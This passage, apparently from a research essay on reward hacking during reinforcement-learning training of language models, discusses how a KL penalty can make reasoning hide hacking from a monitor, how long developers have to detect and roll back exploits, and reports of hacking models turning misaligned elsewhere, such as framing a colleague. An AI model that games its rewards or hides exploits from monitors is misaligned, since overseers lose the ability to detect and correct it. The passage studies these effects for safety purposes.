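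The researchers currently think the penalty acts on the reasoning as well as on the final answer. The reference policy's reasoning usually describes an honest attempt at the problem, so the penalty pulls the trained policy's reasoning back towards describing one, while the reward continues to reinforce the hack. When the researchers applied the penalty only to the answer, the reasoning revealed more of the hacking, but not all of it.

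This might not happen in the training of leading models. The loopholes in the study were simple and worked on every problem, so the models did not need to reason about them. An exploit that takes several steps to work out would be harder to leave out of the reasoning. The researchers also do not know whether leading developers still use KL penalties, and they call for tests with larger models and more realistic environments.

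If the effect does occur, it shortens the response window by delaying detection. Suppose, as a worst case, that the penalty makes the reasoning useless to the *Terminal Wrench* monitor, which then catches only 44% of hacks. An alarm set to go off when the monitor flags 10% of rollouts would do so when 13% of rollouts were hacks, instead of 6.5%.

With β at 0.05, the window for the one-in-a-thousand exploit would shrink from 37 steps to 27, the same as with readable reasoning and no penalty. The penalty would still delay takeover, but it would not give developers any extra time to respond. For the one-in-a-million exploit, the window would shrink from 72 steps to 54, which is still twice as long as without the penalty. Developers who use a KL penalty should measure how well their monitor works with the penalty on, rather than assume that its previous detection rate still applies.

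### Where delay is enough

Delay is most useful when training is finite and monitored, and when developers can undo the effects of training. A team that plans to train for 100 steps does not need a constraint that prevents hacking forever. One that delays hacking until step 180 in most runs would usually be enough. Measuring the final hacking rate, as Wong and colleagues prefer, makes more sense when training continues until the policy's behaviour settles.

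But developers may extend a run past its planned length if it is going well. They may also start a later stage of training from the finished policy, and a delay measured on a fresh model may not apply to that policy.

Undoing the effects of hacking requires checkpoints from well before it becomes visible. CHERRL's agent dated the start of hacking 82 steps late in one case. In Beigi and colleagues' run, the model could explain exploits 61 steps before hacking passed the threshold. At three minutes a step, going back 80 steps means repeating only four hours of training, which is worth doing if it removes the exploit. But Beigi and colleagues started all of their experimental copies from step 180, so their results don't show whether an earlier checkpoint would have kept hacking from returning quickly.

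Returning to an earlier checkpoint is not enough if the affected model's outputs have already gone into other training data. OpenAI's *Where the goblins came from* (2026) describes how this happened with a mostly harmless habit. After the launch of GPT-5.1, the word "goblin" became 175% more common in ChatGPT's answers. OpenAI noticed the rise in November 2025 but did not find it especially alarming. Months later, it traced the habit to a reward for a "Nerdy" personality, which tended to give higher scores to answers that mentioned goblins or gremlins.

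Answers in the Nerdy personality were 2.5% of the total but contained two thirds of the mentions of goblins. The habit had also spread to answers without that personality, and OpenAI found many examples of it in the data for fine-tuning GPT-5.5, which had started training before the company found the cause. This is a borderline case of reward hacking, since creature metaphors are arguably one way to sound playful. But OpenAI took months to respond, so a constraint that delayed the spread of the habit by a few hundred training steps might have made little difference.

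Delay also gives little protection against exploits that the developers can't detect. More time to respond doesn't help if they don't know there is a problem, and further training may strengthen the exploit until the run ends. The constraint still helps if the run ends before the exploit spreads, but the developers would not know whether that had happened.

Exploiting a reward may also affect how a model behaves elsewhere. Anthropic researchers reported in 2025 that models that learned to hack the company's training environments also became misaligned in unrelated tests. When Golechha and colleagues repeated the experiment with open models, hacking was common but the wider misalignment was inconsistent. In a test about framing a colleague, one of their most misaligned models behaved badly in 65% of trials. But its overall increase in misalignment was less clearly significant, because a comparison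 model trained without the loopholes had also become slightly more misaligned.

Beigi and colleagues found that misalignment on unrelated questions rose with the combined score, but about 45 steps later. Because both rose during training, the correlation is only weak evidence that one caused the other. If skill at exploiting evaluators does cause harm after deployment, stopping a run just before takeover would be too late. In their run, a developer worried about that skill would have had to act by about step 103, when the model could explain exploits, rather than wait for sustained hacking at step 164.
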